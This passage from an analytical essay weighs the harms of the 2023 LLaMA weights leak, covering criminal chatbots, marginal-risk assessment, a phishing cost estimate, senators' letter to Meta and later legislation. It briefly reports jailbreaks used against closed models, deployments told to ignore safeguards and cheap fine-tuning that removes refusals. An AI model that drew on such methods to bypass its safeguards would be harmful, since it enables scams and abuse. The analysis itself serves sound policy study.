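Kapoor and Narayanan said what would change their minds. If there were still no reports of malicious use after the next few months, they said, people should rethink the risk. Evidence that open models enabled more cybercrime than ChatGPT already did would count against releasing them.

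Stella Biderman of EleutherAI feared that the leak would make developers trust researchers less and share fewer models. This didn't happen at Meta, which released its next model on looser terms four months later. Other developers may have held models back because of the leak, but they would have had little reason to say so.

### Documented cases

| Case | Date | Model | From the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
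| BasedGPT, a chatbot that wrote Tinder messages and hate speech | March 2023 | LLaMA-13B | Its maker said no |
| Allie, a chatbot for sexual role-play | June 2023 | Based on LLaMA, size unknown | Unknown |
| Two public chatbots for cybercrime | 2023 | Pygmalion-13B, based on LLaMA-13B | Unknown |
| FreedomGPT, a paid chatbot | 2023 | A modified Llama 2 | No |
| ChatBIT, a Chinese military research project | June 2024 | Probably Llama 2 13B | Probably not |

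The Tinder case was fairly minor. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, used LLaMA to power a bot on the chat service Discord, and members asked it what to say to their matches. Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches* reported that they had to paste its replies into Tinder by hand, and that it was unclear whether anyone had got a date. In Vice's own tests, GPT-4 wrote better profiles than LLaMA did.

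Vice described the model as the leaked one, and the two senators cited its article in the letter that Hawley published. But *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download. He had an obvious reason to say so, since using a leaked copy could have got him into trouble with Meta. The paper also reported that users got the bot to produce hate speech.

The chatbot Allie posed as an 18-year-old woman and acted out rape and abuse fantasies. Futurism retold the story from *The Washington Post*, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* lists Allie as an "alleged" exploitation of LLaMA. Neither says how Allie's creator got the weights. Meta said at the time that somebody had obtained and published GPT-4 x Alpaca outside its approval process. Tutorials on "uncensored" chatbots featured this modified version of LLaMA. Meta's statement is probably the closest thing to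 an official link between the leak and such content.

There is much better evidence on criminal chatbots, which people sell or share for writing malware and scam messages. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 paid services. They also found 198 public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can publish their own. To identify the model behind each, they read source code and hosting pages and watched network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier on the output of six likely models.

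Of the 198 public chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 22 on other closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two on Pygmalion-13B. Lin and colleagues could tie seven of the paid services to a particular model. Six used OpenAI's models, and FreedomGPT used a modified Llama 2. Criminals mostly got around OpenAI's restrictions with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues collected 182 of them.

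These numbers probably undercount LLaMA. Users of Poe and FlowGPT could choose only from the models those platforms offered, and anyone running LLaMA at home would not have been counted. Lin and colleagues also failed to obtain five of the paid services, including WormGPT, which took in more than $28,000 in two months.

Even so, the study partly answers the question Kapoor and Narayanan had raised. Malicious use appeared within months, and the number of services grew quickly from April 2023. But most of the identified chatbots ran on closed models, and two older OpenAI models wrote better malware and phishing emails than either Pygmalion-13B or the modified Llama 2.

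ChatBIT is a clearer case of someone ignoring Meta's ban on military use. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's leading research academy, described the chatbot in a June 2024 paper. Reporting for Reuters, Pomfret and Pang (2024) identify the underlying model as Llama 2 13B, as does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* gives it as Llama-13B, which would be the model leaked in 2023. That article draws on Reuters' reporting, so it probably left out the "2".

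Influence operations are the biggest gap in the evidence. Three of the 14 paid services advertised that they could write misinformation, but Lin and colleagues tested the services only on malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. Their results don't show whether any propaganda campaign used LLaMA.

### The marginal-risk method

A list of cases can't show how much harm a release caused, because people might have done the same things with another tool. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed estimating it in six steps:

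1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Find out which defenses already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
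6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven published studies of misuse against its steps for assessing risk and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six hadn't shown that open models added risk, though their analysis wasn't necessarily wrong.

The method doesn't always favor release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator on photos of a particular person. Several of the authors already had a stake in the debate, including Narayanan, Biderman and Joelle Pineau of Meta, which had by then released Llama 2.

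### Phishing as a worked case

One of the seven studies was about spear phishing, or scam messages written for one particular person. Kapoor and colleagues found that it described the threat clearly but didn't analyze how well existing email protections work or whether open models help people get past them. The study by Lin and colleagues fills some of these gaps.

Suppose a scammer with few skills wants to send 1,000 emails, each tailored to its recipient. The prices are illustrative. Paying someone $6 an hour to spend ten minutes on each email would cost $1,000. A closed model that charges $2 per million tokens would cost $1, assuming 500 tokens per email including the prompt. LLaMA-7B on a MacBook, at 55 milliseconds per token, would take about three hours to write 1,000 emails of 200 tokens each, and the only cost would be electricity.

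Language models therefore cut a scammer's writing costs by a factor of about a thousand, but nearly all of that saving was available without the leak. Using LLaMA saved the scammer at most one more dollar.

The emails then have to get past a spam filter. Lin and colleagues ran the output of nine paid services through a filter called OOPSpam. Only 13% of FreedomGPT's emails were both readable and undetected, compared with 67% for WolfGPT, which used an older OpenAI model. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, about a third as long as the others', so they contained fewer words that the filter treats as suspicious. Each service wrote only a small number of emails, so the percentages are rough.

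Recipients are the next defense against phishing. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognized 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of those written by people before GPT-3.5 came out. This may not mean the chatbots' emails were worse written, because most of them urgently demanded account details or money, whereas most of the older ones asked the recipient to get in touch or open a document, which looks less suspicious. Participants also suspected more than a third of the harmless emails, and the survey hid the sender's address, which is often the best clue.

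The leaked LLaMA did offer scammers freedom from refusals and account bans. That is a large advantage only if those controls work, and the 182 jailbreaks suggest that in 2023 they often didn't. Lin and colleagues also compared the chatbots' emails with 71 recent real phishing emails and found no close match. This is weak evidence, because 71 is a tiny sample and a language model can word the same scam differently every time.

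Emails written with LLaMA should not have been much harder to defend against than emails written by people. A filter that checks the sender, links and attachments works the same way whoever wrote the text. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected software to recognize AI-written text fairly well in bulk. Such software might help a researcher measure a spam campaign, but it doesn't help much with a single email, especially now that so many people use AI to write ordinary ones.

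The biggest assumption here is that closed models stay easy to misuse. If OpenAI had stopped nearly all jailbreaks, the leaked model would have been far more valuable to scammers. The estimate also covers only single emails, while Normal Tech considered long, personalized conversations the greater danger. A person has to spend hours on each of those, so automating them saves much more labor. Still, the leak probably added very little to phishing in 2023. Ladish may have been right that AI would lead to more phishing, but scammers didn't need LLaMA's weights for that.

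### The NTIA report and later evidence

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a government report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, prepared the report and received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

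The agency also assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones and other existing technology. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, for example by tracking how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. But it warned that evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after the developer had released it, when it would be too late to recall the copies.

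More recent evidence shows that open models are widespread and that people remove their safeguards, but it provides less information about how much harm follows. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran open models through a program called Ollama and were reachable from the internet. Llama was the most common model family, but that category doesn't separate the version leaked in 2023 from its successors.

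At least 201 of these computers, or about one in 870, used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher because the researchers could see only some of the instructions. A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) lists potential uses ranging from hacking and scams to child sexual abuse material. However, the researchers mostly measured opportunities for crime, and their scans could not reach models on properly secured home computers.

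The most worrying evidence concerns terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a test of 27 models, 23 of them open. The organization Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses to harmful requests and found that about a third gave real help beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web.

Openness didn't predict which models were safest. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3 both ranked at the top. But two models whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and removing it is much easier with open weights. The article cites a case where less than $200 of fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1%.

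Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The article doesn't divide these between open and closed models, so we can't tell from them what open weights added. But the cases make it harder to repeat the 2023 argument that malicious use is mostly hypothetical.

### Why the leak's own effect is hard to isolate

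Nobody has a record of how people used LLaMA comparable to the usage records OpenAI gets from its own servers. In March 2023, The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* asked whether anyone would be able to detect misuse of the model. Misuse by people running it at home was mostly undetectable.

Even if investigators traced a scam to LLaMA, they couldn't tell from the output whether the scammer had used a leaked copy or an official one, because the files matched. They would need the scammer's computer or a confession.

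The release of other models soon afterwards makes the leak's harm even harder to estimate. Falcon's 40-billion-parameter model, which was almost as good as LLaMA-33B, came out in late May 2023. Llama 2 followed on 18 July, 137 days after the date usually given for the leak. If everyone who misused the leaked model would otherwise have waited for Llama 2 and done the same things with it, the leak would have added about four and a half months to their misuse, however long it lasted.

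That calculation assumes Meta would have released Llama 2 at the same time and on the same terms without the leak. If the leak made an open release more likely, it is also partly responsible for both the harm and the good that people did with Llama 2 and its successors. These effects could easily be larger than anything that happened in the first four months, but there is no way to measure them.

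### Precedent and cumulative effects

Comparing each release with what is already available can make a series of releases look harmless when their total effect isn't, because each model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every new open model raises some kind of harm by 5%, nobody will worry much about any one of them, but after 15 releases the harm will have doubled.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related argument in his newsletter a few days after the leak. He wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so every widely distributed model created another risk that somebody would discover a dangerous ability. CyberScoop also quotes his warning of a "race to the bottom" in which developers move from maximum control to maximum spread. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to closed models, but the view could still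 be correct.

Small effects can add up for a single user too. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that encouragement and minor corrections over a long conversation may be enough to help a would-be terrorist, even if the model never reveals one decisive secret.

The best reply is that assessors of marginal risk can choose a baseline other than last month's models. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives, such as a more restricted release, and an assessor could also compare 15 open releases with none, which would capture their combined risk. In practice, though, a world without open models is much harder to study than the tools people already have, so most assessments will probably use existing tools as the baseline.

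It doesn't answer Clark, because nobody can estimate the added risk of an ability they don't know about. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such "unknown unknowns". No hidden danger of this kind seems to have turned up in LLaMA, but Clark's argument has more force for the much stronger models that have long since replaced it. A British and American government evaluation cited in *Guardrails Under Test* found that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model from July 2026, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a cyberattack.

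### Counting the benefits the same way

*Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models had done far more good than harm and that openness "creates more benefits all around", but it didn't count the benefits or the harms. Under the marginal-risk method, a benefit should be included only if it wouldn't have happened without the leak.

Some safety research needs model weights. Normal Tech mentions research into whether language models build an internal model of the world, which outsiders can't settle by looking at answers from an API. Kapoor and colleagues list a study showing that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, and another that used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones. The second kind lets outsiders find weaknesses in products whose weights they can't see.

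But much of this work didn't depend on LLaMA, let alone on the leak. The list covers research on eight families of models, and its example of explaining a model's behavior from its internal parts used the much older GPT-2. Academics could also apply to Meta for access. The leak therefore mostly helped research by people whom Meta had rejected, hadn't answered or would never have considered, and mostly in the months before Llama 2.

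Those people benefited from it more as users and programmers than as safety researchers. They tested llama.cpp on cheap hardware and worked out how to run large models in little memory, which remained useful after LLaMA. In the SentinelLABS scans, 72% of the model formats on exposed computers used 4 bits per weight. The leak probably sped this up, but Gerganov had built 4-bit quantization into his speech software before LLaMA existed, so even without the leak, hobbyists would probably have used it on Llama 2 within days of its release.

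## The senators' letter: its claims, its questions and the answers on record

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, three months after the leak. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and what it would change now that anyone could get the model.

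The subcommittee had held a hearing on AI three weeks earlier. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Nobody from Meta testified. At the hearing, Altman agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI, according to VentureBeat. Some critics of the letter later emphasized this.

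The letter had no legal force, so Meta could decline to answer. To compel an answer, a committee would have had to issue a subpoena, and if Meta still refused, the Senate could have gone to court or asked for a prosecution. Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers by 15 June, nine days after the letter, but didn't mention a subpoena or set a penalty for missing the deadline.

Meta still had reasons to take the letter seriously. The senators could call Zuckerberg to a hearing or write a law governing Meta's next model. They also pointed out that Meta was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. But answering had risks, because knowingly lying to a congressional inquiry can be a crime and anything Meta wrote could be used in a lawsuit.

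### What the senators argued

Blumenthal and Hawley did not oppose open models as such, and they stated the case for openness fairly. They wrote that people with access to the full model can find flaws and do research that is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They also worried that concentrating AI expertise in a few large firms would stifle competition. Meta had made a similar argument about research in February.

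Their main objection was that nobody can correct an open model after its release. They acknowledged that people had also abused closed models, citing a report by Europol, the European police agency, on criminal uses of ChatGPT. But they argued that, at the technology's current stage of development, a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it after discovering abuse, while a downloaded model stays available to criminals.

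The senators were right that developers have more control over closed models than open ones, but that control didn't always help in practice. Most of the criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues traced ran on closed models, whose developers had the power to correct them but hadn't yet succeeded.

The senators then called the leak predictable, and wrote that with such minimal protections Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". This is their strongest point. Solaiman had warned in the same month that vetting can't reliably contain a downloadable model, although Meta could answer that OPT-175B hadn't leaked.

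The senators also wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They wrote "appears" because they were inferring this from what Meta had published. Some people at the company had thought about the risks beforehand, since Meta's lawyers and policy staff had raised objections, but those objections weren't a risk assessment.

The letter also has a gap in its reasoning. The senators acknowledged that Meta had released LLaMA to approved researchers, then criticized the company for distributing the model in an "unrestrained and permissive manner". That phrase describes the model's spread after the leak better than the access Meta had offered. The senators may have meant that Meta's restrictions were so weak that they were equivalent to having none, which would be a reasonable argument, but the letter doesn't include it.

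The senators also wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its "size and sophistication", but they were wrong about the size, since BLOOM was more than twice as big as the largest LLaMA. LLaMA was new in how good it was for its size, which should have worried the senators more because far more people could run it.

### Checking the evidence

The version of the letter from the U.S. Senate (2023) has six footnotes, which are missing from the copy in the press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Several of the senators' claims look weaker when checked against their sources.

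#### Whether Meta had considered the ethics of release

The senators' harshest charge was that, in LLaMA's research paper and model card, Meta "appears not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests.

Meta wrote in its *LLaMA Model Card*, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, that the training text contained offensive and biased content and that it expected LLaMA to show the same biases. It also named misinformation as a risk. Because the model had not been trained on human feedback, Meta warned that nobody should build it into a product without further work on the risks.

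Touvron and colleagues ran four tests related to these problems. A higher score is worse on the first two and better on the others.

| Test | What it measures | LLaMA-65B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Average toxicity of the text a model adds to a prompt, from 0 to 1 | 0.128 | 0.106 for LLaMA-7B |
| CrowS-Pairs | How often a model finds a stereotype likelier than its opposite | 66.6% | 67.2% for GPT-3, 69.5% for OPT-175B |
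| WinoGender | Working out whom "he", "him" or "his" refers to | 72.1% | 63.3% when the answer goes against a stereotype about jobs |
| TruthfulQA | Share of answers that are true | 57% | 28% for GPT-3 |

In the toxicity test, telling the three smaller models to be polite, respectful and unbiased made their text less toxic, but the same instruction made the largest model's text more toxic, raising its score from 0.128 to 0.141. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

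Meta had measured toxicity and truthfulness as well as bias, and had warned people about the results, so the senators were wrong to suggest that it had published only "technical measurements of bias".

The charge has some merit on a narrower reading, though. The tests cover what LLaMA might write by accident for a well-meaning user. They provide little evidence of what a fraudster could do with it on purpose, and neither document discusses what would happen if the weights got out. Touvron and colleagues did consider one side effect of the release, carbon emissions. They estimated that developing the models had emitted the equivalent of 1,015 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and hoped that sharing them would save others from repeating the training.

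Meta's announcement mentioned misuse in one clause, which gave preventing it as a reason for the noncommercial license. The senators' phrase "not even considered" was therefore too strong, though they could fairly have written that Meta had published no analysis of the risks of release.

The senators also contrasted Meta's documents with OpenAI's. OpenAI had published much more about misuse, including tests in which outside experts tried to get GPT-4 to help with weapons and cyberattacks. But Meta had been much more open about how it built its model.

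#### The note from a son

The senators described a test to show that Meta had done little to restrict LLaMA. They wrote that ChatGPT refuses to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA produces one. They added that LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

The senators gave no footnote for any of this and didn't say who ran the test, which size of model they used or how many attempts they made. These details matter because LLaMA was a base model, which might have continued the request with more writing exercises instead of answering it. If the tester got a neat letter on the first try, they may have been using a fine-tuned version such as Alpaca, which Meta didn't make.

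It would also have been fairer to compare LLaMA with the original GPT-3, which wasn't trained to refuse requests either. But the choice of comparison doesn't affect how useful LLaMA is to a scammer, and the senators were right that people could now download a fairly capable model with no such training.

Training LLaMA to refuse harmful requests before releasing it would have stopped some casual misuse, but people could have cheaply undone that training, and researchers who needed a base model would not have had one. A note asking a parent for money is a poor example of the danger because almost anybody can write one.

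#### Alpaca and Tinder

The senators wrote that Stanford took Alpaca down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". They cited Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* but didn't mention the costs. Gizmodo also wrote that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".

Stanford's remark about its inadequate content filters suggests that troubling responses did play a part, so the senators were partly right. But they missed a better argument, which would have shown the difference they were trying to explain between hosted and downloadable models. Stanford could switch off Alpaca's demo because it ran the demo itself, but it couldn't switch off the versions that other people had trained.

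They also cited people who used LLaMA to "automate conversations on Tinder", though those people were pasting in the bot's suggestions by hand.

#### The 96% figure

The senators' main example of an open model being used for harm was Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They wrote that people had used it to make pornographic deepfakes (fake images or videos of real people), "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time".

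The footnote cites a *Fast Company* article whose headline gives a different statistic, that 96% of deepfake videos are porn. That figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed software to detect such videos. Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 95.8% of the total.

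Ajder and colleagues also found that only women appeared in the videos on the top five deepfake pornography sites, so the senators had understated the figure they meant to give.

The date is a bigger problem, because Deeptrace did its count in June and July 2019 (CNN, 2019) and Stable Diffusion didn't come out until August 2022. The people who made those videos used older face-swapping software, so the count can't show what anyone did with Stable Diffusion. The senators' concern about fake sexual images was justified, but LLaMA produces only text.

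The same report describes a case that would have supported the senators' argument much better. On 23 June 2019, the makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, launched a website for it. Four days later a journalist wrote a critical article, which brought so many visitors that the site crashed. The makers then withdrew the app and announced that "the world is not ready for DeepNude".

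DeepNude's makers acted too late to stop it from spreading. Other people repackaged the software and shared it through torrents and code-sharing sites, and two new websites charged for what they called an improved version. The makers put DeepNude up for sale in July for $30,000 and found an anonymous buyer. Ajder and colleagues concluded that the creators lost control of the app as soon as people could download it. This case supports the senators' argument about release far better than a percentage does, and the app directly harmed the women in the pictures.

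### The nine questions

The senators asked nine numbered questions, the first of which had five further parts. The table condenses them.

| | What the senators asked | What is on the public record | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did Meta assess the chance and effects of a leak? Whom did it approve, how did it protect the model, and who was consulted? | Eligible groups, case-by-case review and a license; press reports of about 4,000 recipients and of internal objections | Whether anyone estimated the chance of a leak, and how the vetting worked |
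| 2 | What has Meta done since the leak to limit damage and track misuse? | Takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub | Whether Meta looked for spam or fraud written with LLaMA on its own platforms |
| 3 | What did Meta do during and after training to prevent abuse? | It filtered its web text and gave the model no training on human feedback | Whether it tested requests about fraud, self-harm or cybercrime |
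| 4 | What has Meta changed because of the leak? | It released Llama 2 six weeks later on looser terms | What it learned from the leak |
| 5 | Did Meta consider an API or a sandbox, and when is full access necessary? | It argued in February that limited access kept researchers from understanding how models work | Whether it considered either option for LLaMA |
| 6 | Does Meta have rules for when a model should stay private? | It published a framework in February 2025 | Whether it had any such rule in 2023 |
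| 7 | How does Meta evaluate risks before a release, and will it publish the results? | The model card and the four tests in the paper | Any evaluation of the release decision itself |
| 8 | Did Meta train LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp? | The paper lists seven sources, none of them a Meta service | Whether users' public posts got in through web crawls |
| 9 | When does Meta use personal data for AI research? | Some later disclosures about Llama 4 | Its full practice in 2023 |

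Meta's documents give a weak answer to question 3. The model card lists one mitigation, a filter that kept web pages if they resembled Wikipedia's text and the pages Wikipedia cites. This would remove a lot of junk, including some abuse. It would probably keep a well-written explanation of how phishing works, because it didn't account for how somebody might use a page.

Meta's 2025 framework answers question 6 better, though it came 20 months late. In it, Meta set out levels of risk, mainly from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, at which it would keep a model inside the company or stop developing it. A model as weak as LLaMA would have been far below those levels.

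Questions 8 and 9 are relevant to the leak because, if Meta had trained LLaMA on private messages, the model might have memorized some, and anybody with the weights could have tried to extract them. Touvron and colleagues reported using only public data, 82% of it from crawls of the web, so it is unlikely that private messages were included. Meta has since changed its practice. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the training data for Llama 4 includes public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot.

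Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a reply to the letter. Meta may have answered privately, since Congress doesn't have to publish its correspondence. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". About a week later, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. The letter alone did not make Meta more cautious about releasing weights.

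### Reactions to the letter

*VentureBeat* asked five experts about the letter, and none defended it. Some suspected that OpenAI had influenced the senators. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was acting through OpenAI because it feared open competitors, as it had feared the free operating system Linux in the 1990s.

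Neither offered any evidence beyond the timing. Parts of the letter are evidence against the suspicion, because senators doing OpenAI a favor would hardly have warned that large AI firms might entrench themselves. The suspicion is still understandable, since Altman had testified to the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and the senators twice held up OpenAI as an example for Meta, once for ChatGPT's refusals and once for its documentation.

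Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on the companies that host open models, and so to regulate open-source AI without passing a law. Such pressure can work on a company that has more to lose from a hearing than from quietly dropping a project. It didn't stop Meta from releasing Llama 2 six weeks after the letter. Smaller developers may have decided not to release models, but such decisions rarely become public.

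Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, defended the release. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but did not consider the risk unacceptable. He pointed out that the best closed models had roughly 175 billion to 512 billion weights, compared with about 60 billion for the largest LLaMA, and that the open GPT-NeoX already had 20 billion. He generally preferred regulating how people use AI to regulating access to it.

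His conclusion may well be right, but the number of weights is a bad reason for it. LLaMA-13B had beaten the much larger GPT-3 on most tests, and LLaMA-65B was further ahead of GPT-NeoX than a threefold difference in size suggests.

Manning and William Falcon both mentioned a new 40-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi, also called Falcon. They considered it better than LLaMA, although the two largest LLaMA models beat it on MMLU. Manning concluded that Meta's release had made little difference to the spread of such models. William Falcon asked what the US government could do about a model from the United Arab Emirates. His question is a good objection to any American rule that covers only American companies. It works less well as a defense of Meta, which couldn't have relied on the Falcon model in February because the model came out almost three months after the leak.

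Vipul Ved Prakash, who co-founded the AI company Together and had helped create a widely used spam filter, said that spammers wouldn't use LLaMA or any other language model because they had cheaper ways to write spam. He was probably right about bulk spam, where one text goes to a million people, but wrong about language models in general, because criminals were soon paying for chatbots that wrote phishing emails. Together also had an interest in the outcome, because it was building open models based on LLaMA's data recipe.

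Prakash compared language models to programming languages, which nobody restricts even though people can use them to write malicious programs. The comparison holds only if a language model helps criminals as little, relative to its benefits, as a programming language does. That may have been true of LLaMA, but Meta hadn't shown it, and the senators were asking Meta to do so.

#### The case for the senators

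The letter's questions are better than its examples. The senators asked Meta, which had promised to "prevent misuse", how it had tried to do so. They did not ask it to stop releasing models or propose to ban anything. A careful developer should have been able to answer most of the questions from its files. Nine days was a short deadline, but it was long enough to send any risk assessment that already existed.

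In its February announcement, Meta had itself said that policymakers should work with researchers and industry on "clear guidelines around responsible AI". Manning also wanted the government and AI developers to agree on rules for releasing models, since there were no laws or strong community norms. To do that, they would need to know how companies made these decisions.

The senators could also argue that the right time to ask was while the stakes were low, because a habit of releasing models first and answering questions later becomes more dangerous as models improve. This argument doesn't depend on LLaMA having done much harm, and it would have been a stronger basis for the letter than the note from a son or the statistic about deepfakes.

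### What followed in Congress

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 for a hearing on principles for regulation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). By then Llama 2 had been out for a week. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the closest thing to a legislative answer to the leak, Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill doesn't mention Meta or LLaMA, so it would be a stretch to say that the leak caused it. But it would require developers to take part in the kind of evaluation that the senators had asked Meta about.

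The Department of Energy would run a testing program for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. In some tests, people as skilled as serious attackers would try to get around a model's safeguards. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill explicitly covers the release of weights. It defines "deploy" as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody, including by releasing an open-source system. A gated release would also count, since the approved researchers receive their own copies, but a theft would not, because the developer must be the one who provides access.

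LLaMA would have been far too small for the bill to apply. The bill covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training a model like LLaMA takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the largest version, with 65.2 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needed about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/180 of the threshold. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's count, which is also below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

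The senators' concerns had also changed since 2023, when they wrote about spam, fraud, harassment and malware. The 2025 bill is mainly about weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control or deceives its developers. A model that excelled at writing scam emails might not count as dangerous under the bill's definitions.

The bill's text would require developers to take part in the tests, but a company that cooperated fully could still publish the weights of a model that did badly, at least until Congress adopted a stricter permanent system. The department would have a year to recommend one.

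The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. In early 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as not enacted (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

### What an adequate risk assessment would have contained

In question 1, the senators asked how likely LLaMA was to reach people without authorization and what the repercussions would be if it did. Meta could have roughly estimated both in February 2023.

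The likelihood of a leak depends on time as well as on the number of recipients. If Meta sent the weights to 1,000 people, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in any given week, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% in the first week, 63% within ten weeks and over 99% within a year. Meta didn't know the weekly chance, but it could have tried several values. With this many recipients, any plausible value would have made a leak within a year a serious possibility, and most would have made it likely.

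To estimate the repercussions, Meta would have had to test what people could do with LLaMA after fine-tuning it, since its own researchers had already improved the largest model that way.

Meta could have run a useful experiment by asking four groups of people to write phishing emails, one using a fine-tuned LLaMA, one using GPT-NeoX-20B, one using ChatGPT and one using no AI. Other people would then have judged the emails without knowing who had written them. If the LLaMA group had done no better than the ChatGPT group, the leak would have added little to the danger of phishing. Meta could have repeated the experiment for malware and disinformation. Its toxicity scores measure how offensive the model is when nobody is trying to misuse it, so they could not replace these experiments.

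Meta could then have compared its plan with keeping LLaMA behind an API. Sending out the weights is the better choice if their extra value to researchers, compared with API access, is greater than the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would add. If a leak is almost certain, Meta has to believe that the extra value is greater than the harm, which is nearly the same test it would apply to publishing the weights for everyone.

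The gate would still have some value if it held for long enough, because *H* shrinks as other developers release similar models. Nobody could have put exact numbers on *B* or *H*, but to write the comparison down, Meta would have had to decide whether it could accept everyone having LLaMA. If it could, the gate mostly inconvenienced researchers. Otherwise, Meta shouldn't have sent out the files. Given how little harm anyone has since traced to the leak, I think the comparison would probably have favored release.

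In March 2023, the Stanford team behind Alpaca, a model that had cost it less than $600, published a short version of such reasoning. Taori and colleagues wrote that their recipe would show bad actors what was possible, but might also lead other people to prepare defenses sooner. Because the recipe was so simple, they thought that also publishing the data and code would add very little risk. They concluded that the benefits to researchers outweighed the dangers, but didn't estimate either. Their reasoning would therefore not have fully answered question 1, though readers could at least see the argument and disagree with it.

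The senators also asked whom Meta had consulted and which other safeguards it had considered. A proper assessment would have recorded the lawyers' objections and Zuckerberg's reasons for overruling them. It would have included a plan for a leak, naming someone who could disable a download link at night and someone at Facebook who would watch for a rise in machine-written spam. Before running any tests, Meta would have had to decide which results would make it hold the model back.

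## Choosing how to release Llama 2

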